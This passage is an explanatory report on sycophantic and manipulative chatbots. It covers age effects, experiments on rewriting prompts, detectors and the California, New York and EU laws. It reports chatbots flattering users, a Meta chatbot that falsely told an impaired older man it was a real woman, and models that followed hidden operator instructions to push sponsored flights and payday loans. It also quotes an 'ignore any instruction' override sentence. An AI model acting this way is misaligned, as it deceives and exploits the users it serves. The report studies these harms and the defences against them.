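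Testing the same people again at 70 would help, but by then chatbot designs would have changed as well. A person's age is the calendar year minus the year of birth, give or take a few months. Any two of these determine the third, so statistics alone can't show which of them is responsible for a steady trend. Researchers can make more progress by measuring the suspected causes directly, such as memory for sources, reading speed or years spent online.

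Old results may not apply to today's older users. People who were 70 when Gaeth and Heath published their experiments were born in 1917, while people who are 70 now were born in 1956 and may have used computers at work for thirty years. But chatbots are fairly new to every generation, so younger users' longer experience of online shops may not help them much to recognise a flattering reply.

Differences in education can look like an effect of age. Suppose that graduates recognise a tactic 60% of the time and everyone else 40% of the time, whatever their age. If half of younger people are graduates but only a fifth of older people are, the younger group will recognise it 50% of the time and the older group 44%. This gap comes entirely from education, so it will shrink as more educated generations grow old.

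Cognitive impairment and loneliness affect some older people severely and others not at all, so an average for the whole age group can mislead. The National Institute of Justice lists both as risk factors for fraud. If ten older people in 100 had an impairment and accepted 60% of false claims, while the other 90 accepted 20%, the same as younger people, the older group's average would be 24%, which describes neither the ten nor the 90. A warning aimed at everyone over 65 would be unnecessary for most of them and probably too weak for the rest.

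Laboratory studies can't fill this gap if they exclude the people at greatest risk. Skurnik and colleagues screened out anyone with a serious medical disorder or impairment. Their result is therefore more likely to reflect normal ageing, but it doesn't show how much faster someone with dementia would forget a warning. Studies also need to measure loneliness separately from age, since plenty of young people are lonely and many old people are not.

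### Age in the chatbot experiments

Very little of the research on flattering chatbots applies to older users. Shi and colleagues interviewed only people aged 18 to 29 about manipulative replies, and most participants in the experiment with warning banners were between 25 and 44. Researchers do study older adults' views of conversational AI, for example in *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), but that paper is about how older adults perceive a chatbot's explanations.

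Cheng and colleagues checked whether age changed the effect of flattery. Participants' average age was 37.9 in their first experiment with imagined disputes, and 35.6 in the one where people discussed a dispute of their own. In the imagined disputes, older participants felt less in the right, by 0.14 points on a seven-point scale for every ten years of age. When discussing their own disputes, older participants were less willing to make amends, by 0.15 points for every ten years. These figures combine people who met a flattering chatbot with those who met a critical one, so they don't show whether age affects how easily a chatbot sways someone.

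If age affects how people respond to flattery, the gap between their responses to the flattering and the critical chatbot should change with age. The imagined disputes gave one hint that it does. Flattery increased participants' inclination to use the chatbot again by about half a point on average, but this increase was 0.23 points smaller for every ten years of age. Taken literally, this means flattery would make a 70-year-old slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again. But the researchers tested many combinations of traits and outcomes, and once they corrected for this, the result was well within what chance could produce.

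The experiment also cannot rule out an effect of age. That estimate is so uncertain that the experiment would probably have missed a difference of up to about 0.86 points between people of 30 and 70, which is larger than the average effect. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two age groups in how much flattery sways them, researchers would need about 800 people for each combination of age group and chatbot, or 3,200 altogether. They would also need to recruit outside online survey panels to find people who are unused to computers.

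Attitudes to AI had a clearer effect than age. A flattering reply made people feel more in the right about an imagined dispute, and this effect grew by 0.31 points with each additional point on a scale of how favourably they viewed AI, a result that held after the correction. An older person who distrusts AI might therefore resist its flattery better than an enthusiastic student, but because of her distrust rather than her age.

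### A death after conversations with a Meta chatbot

In August 2025, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who was cognitively impaired after a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta had created. The chatbot repeatedly told him that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. In March he set out to meet "Billie", fell while hurrying to catch a train, and died three days later.

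One death isn't enough to estimate how often such conversations harm older people, because that requires knowing how many older people talk to companion characters and what happens to the others. The case is also weak evidence about the effect of age, since a younger man with the same impairment might have believed the same messages.

Wongbandue's case shows a limit of the experiments on labels. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, almost everyone already knew that they were talking to an AI, so telling them so could hardly change anything. Wongbandue seems not to have known this, or not to have kept it in mind, and for someone in his position being told could matter more than any warning about flattery. According to Reuters, Messenger did display a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed it off the screen. Even if he had read it, he would have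 had to remember it each time the chatbot later claimed to be real.

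## Protections that do not depend on the user's suspicion

Some protections could help a user who never reads a notice and suspects nothing. Software can reword her message before the chatbot answers it, developers can change how the chatbot replies, someone else can judge the reply, and a law can limit what the company may offer. Some protections still take effort, such as making a habit of asking neutral questions, but a user can do this without believing that her chatbot flatters her.

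### Turning statements into questions

In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether the wording of a message affects how sycophantic the reply is. They started with 40 yes/no questions on which reasonable people could disagree, about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), with versions for and against. They also wrote the beliefs and convictions in the third person ("The user believes that...").

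GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 messages ten times. Two language models then scored the replies from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement.

Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to plain statements showed more, replies to beliefs more still, and replies to convictions slightly more than replies to beliefs. First-person wording also raised the scores slightly compared with third-person wording. Dubois and colleagues put the gap between questions and all other wordings at 24 percentage points of the scale. Since the median score was 1 out of 15, a minority of more sycophantic replies must account for most of that gap.

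Some of the gap may come from the scoring. A neutral question contains no opinion, so a reply to it can hardly be scored as agreeing too much. The lower scores therefore don't show that the advice was more accurate, which the researchers couldn't check because their questions had no correct answers.

They then had models turn statements into questions before answering, and compared this with telling them to answer "without being sycophantic". The table shows how much each method lowered the odds of a reply scoring above any given level of sycophancy, compared with replies to the unchanged statement. The figures are converted from the paper's estimates.

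| Method | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|
| The model has instructions not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| The model turns the statement into a question, then answers it | 62% |
| A separate model writes the question, and the answering model gets only that | 81% |

Ruth could make the same change herself:

- Before: "I am convinced that a shop selling only candles would make money."
- After: "Would a shop selling only candles make money?"

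An instruction not to be sycophantic leaves Ruth's conviction in the message, so the model still has an opinion to agree with. Rewriting her statement as a question removes that opinion. This would also explain why using a separate model to rewrite the statement worked best, because the answering model never received the original. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" keeps the opinion, and it reduced sycophancy less than the plain instruction did. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

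The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a shorter summary of the research, suggests that developers add the rewriting step to the chatbot's standing instructions. Users would then benefit without knowing about it. But rewriting can lose information. Ruth's question leaves out that she has no supplier or sales estimate, which a good adviser would want to know. She should keep such facts and leave out only her opinion.

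Dubois and colleagues measured what models wrote but did not test whether users resisted it. Nobody has shown that people who ask questions end up with a more realistic view of their plans, or how much they would miss being agreed with. The experiment also used single messages. In a long conversation, Ruth may have revealed her hopes ten messages earlier, and asking a neutral question won't remove them from the conversation.

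### Keeping commercial instructions out of recommendations

Users can also word a request so that it leaves the chatbot little room to sell. *Just Ask for a Table* compares four sentences that a user could add to a request. In its experiment, the operator of a travel site told models to favour sponsored airlines, and each model then had to help a user choose between a sponsored flight and another that cost about half as much.

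| Added to the request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Same, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

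The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The last sentence of the prompt also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was always more expensive. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well. Unlike the request to ignore sponsorship, this rule doesn't require the user to suspect anything, but it helps only when she can say what she wants in terms the model can't easily reinterpret. Ruth has no measure like a ticket price to use in deciding whether to open a shop.

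Instructions to be fair worked less well. When the operator told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, the model still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. It would be safer if the model making the recommendation never learned who had paid. A separate system could then add advertisements, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT. This separation could matter a great deal, since in Salvi's experiment, instructions to promote certain books more than doubled the share of people who chose one.

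It is uncertain how much this separation would lower user approval. *LLMAdBench* (2026) keeps the question, answer and advertisement the same across its tests while varying the advertisement's position and whether it has a label. It raises the possibility that an advertisement inside an answer reads smoothly without a label but feels intrusive with one. If so, companies that label their advertisements honestly would have a reason to keep them apart from the answer. These tests concern what people prefer, which may differ from what influences them least.

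Separation matters most for users who can't compare offers. In another test in *Just Ask for a Table*, operators told models to promote payday lenders, and a user then described financial distress. The two OpenAI models mentioned such lenders or loans in all 200 replies, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Both OpenAI models are now old, and a few of the mentions may have been warnings. But someone who urgently needs money is unlikely to ask for a neutral table, and the paper did not test whether asking for one would have helped.

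### Adding what flattery leaves out

When a user describes a quarrel, a chatbot could bring up the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that replies endorsing the user did this less often, and they suggest that leaving it out may narrow users' attention to their own side. Their comparison of the texts was exploratory, so it can't show that adding the other person's view would make users more willing to apologise.

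A later experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gives some reason for doubt. One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at considering that person's perspective, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. Cheng compared the sycophantic chatbot with a critical one, so the two results are compatible. A chatbot may therefore have to argue for the other person's side as well as stop endorsing the user's.

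Asking the user a question may not be enough. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that people with opposite leanings moved closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. The number of questions it asked made no difference. These are correlations from tasks such as investing money, but they suggest that telling a user "Your friend may have felt left out" could work better than asking "How do you think your friend felt?"

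The same study found no sign that flattery makes criticism easier to accept, so a company can't easily defend compliments as a way to get people to listen, at least for decisions like these.

Removing agreement altogether does lower users' approval. In another of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the neutral one felt less emotional support (d = 0.54) and less recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but the two groups gave similar ratings for practical advice and new perspectives. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot also got lower ratings for respect and satisfaction. Both chatbots were also less warm, so a friendly one that supplied the missing arguments might lose less approval.

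### Automatic detection and other people's opinions

Software could also check replies for sycophancy and alert the user. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such detectors in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, but only for one kind of sycophancy, in which the chatbot changes its verdict to match the user's stated preference.

Researchers asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, 30 times per choice. They kept a choice only if the model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In new conversations, they stated a preference opposite to the model's verdict and asked again. They counted a reply as sycophantic if the verdict changed to match the stated preference. The share of sycophantic replies ranged from 5% to 56% across models, and more capable models changed their verdicts less often.

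Jiang and colleagues call these reversals harmful, but they did not measure harm. They also assume that a preference gives the model no relevant information, which is doubtful for some choices. For example, whether a hobby is good for someone depends partly on whether they enjoy it.

The detectors got only the reply, without the user's message or the model's earlier verdict. The best detector overall was right 65% of the time on average, on tests where guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy was 80% for Mistral's models, 62% for OpenAI's and 54% for Google's Gemini models. Nearly all the detectors failed on replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model tested.

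Detectors trained on one family of models usually performed worse on another. Training on nine open models together gave much better results on OpenAI's models, even compared with training on OpenAI's models themselves. The tests may not have been equally difficult, so it is hard to predict how a detector would perform on next year's chatbots.

At the current level of accuracy, alerts would mostly be false alarms. If 12% of 1,000 replies were reversals, the average for OpenAI's models in the study, a detector that correctly classified about 62% of reversals and 62% of other replies would flag about 410 replies. Only about 75 of those would be reversals, so a user who followed the alerts would distrust a lot of sound advice.

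Jiang and colleagues want to alert users but did not show them any of the detector's verdicts, and nobody else appears to have tested this kind of detector with users. The DISARM interface greatly reduced a chatbot's influence by tagging its manipulative wording. But that chatbot really was manipulating people, and the tags named its particular tactics. The detectors here only classify a reply, and they are often wrong. They also wouldn't catch the compliment about Ruth's instinct for customers, because excessive praise is outside their scope.

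The method that Jiang and colleagues used to label replies may be more useful than the detectors. A company or an auditor can repeatedly ask a model the same question while stating opposite preferences, and count how often its verdict changes. This measures how sycophantic the model is without judging any single reply. An app could also show the user both answers, though each check would need extra computing power.

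A user can also get an outside opinion from another person. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) lists six strategies that Anthropic recommends against sycophancy, including using neutral language, checking information elsewhere and talking to someone you trust. But flattery may make users less likely to talk to someone. In an experiment with 592 people, also reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked their situation through enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (d = 0.18). Ruth would be better protected if she arranged to see her accountant before asking the chatbot.

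### Laws that require companies to inform users

Most of the duties in California's SB 243 concern information. The law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight*, a law firm's note. It requires companies to:

- tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human;
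- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and by default remind them of this at least every three hours and suggest a break;
- maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in such conduct.

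The last two duties go beyond informing users, since they affect what the chatbot may produce. From July 2027, companies must also report each year on crisis referrals and their suicide protocols. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. But the law has no rule against flattery, emotional appeals when a user says goodbye, or hidden selling.

New York passed a similar law in 2025. Pluribus News reports that it requires referrals to crisis services and recurring reminders that the chatbot isn't human. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

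These notices could help someone in Wongbandue's position, but most users already know they are talking to an AI. The AI label in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues made no detectable difference, and neither their sycophancy warning nor Salvi's "Sponsored" labels reliably reduced a chatbot's influence. A notice that showed users the chatbot's persuasive instructions was more promising, but these AI-disclosure rules require much less than that.

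### Laws that require companies to change the product

New York's newer law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, limits the chatbot's behaviour. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to both the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June 2027, but Bot Mutiny could not reconcile that date with the law's text.

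The law bans 12 kinds of feature for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not checked. One is output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy with the user". Others include claims to have human emotions, emotional appeals, personal opinions, and the use of health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law's definition of a chatbot seems broad enough to cover general assistants as well as companion apps, although no court has ruled on this.

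The text doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, objected to the bill's vague terms and argued that it would effectively eliminate adaptive tutoring and some special education tools. The association's members have a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, but part of the objection is fair. The law bans opinions as well as flattery, so a tutoring chatbot could not tell a pupil "I think this argument is weak", although it could make the same criticism impersonally.

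The law also doesn't cover some tactics chatbots use to delay a goodbye. A chatbot that begs a child not to leave would probably break the rule on emotional appeals. But "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" contains no obvious emotional appeal, and it kept people chatting longest in De Freitas's experiment. The ban on optimising for engagement applies only when such optimisation overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.

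Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort the behaviour of people of any age and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Sycophancy that arises by accident in training might not count as purposeful, and an extra minute of conversation is not significant harm. The ban would much more clearly cover a hidden instruction to steer people towards ruinous loans.

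The table compares the main duties with the evidence for them.

| Duty | Kind | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users the chatbot is an AI | Inform | California, New York, EU | No detectable benefit for people who already know |
| Remind minors to take a break | Inform | California | Not tested in the experiments on flattery or goodbyes |
| Avoid flattery and sycophancy | Change the product | New York, from January 2027 | Endorsing replies made adults feel more in the right than critical ones did |
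| Avoid emotional appeals | Change the product | New York, from January 2027 | Pleas at a goodbye kept adults in the conversation longer |
| Stop using older personal information | Change the product | New York, from January 2027 | Adding a user profile increased unwarranted agreement in tests on models |
| Avoid manipulation that causes significant harm | Change the product | EU | Hidden instructions changed beliefs and choices, but the experiments did not test for serious harm |

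The evidence for changing the product is more direct, because the experiments varied the chatbot's behaviour and measured the effects on users. But most participants were adults, while New York's law is meant for minors. No one has tested the law itself, and companies may respond by removing only the most obvious compliments.

Enforcement will therefore depend on how officials measure sycophancy. A single compliment is hard to judge, but repeated tests that present the chatbot with opposite preferences could expose a pattern. California may provide a model for such checks. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that a California law signed in September requires developers to assess chatbots' risks to children and submit to independent audits. Levy also reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under existing consumer protection laws, claiming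 that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

Oddly, New York's age check lets companies flatter adults who prove their age but not those who decline. If Ruth lived there and declined, the company would have to give her a chatbot without flattery or refuse to serve her.
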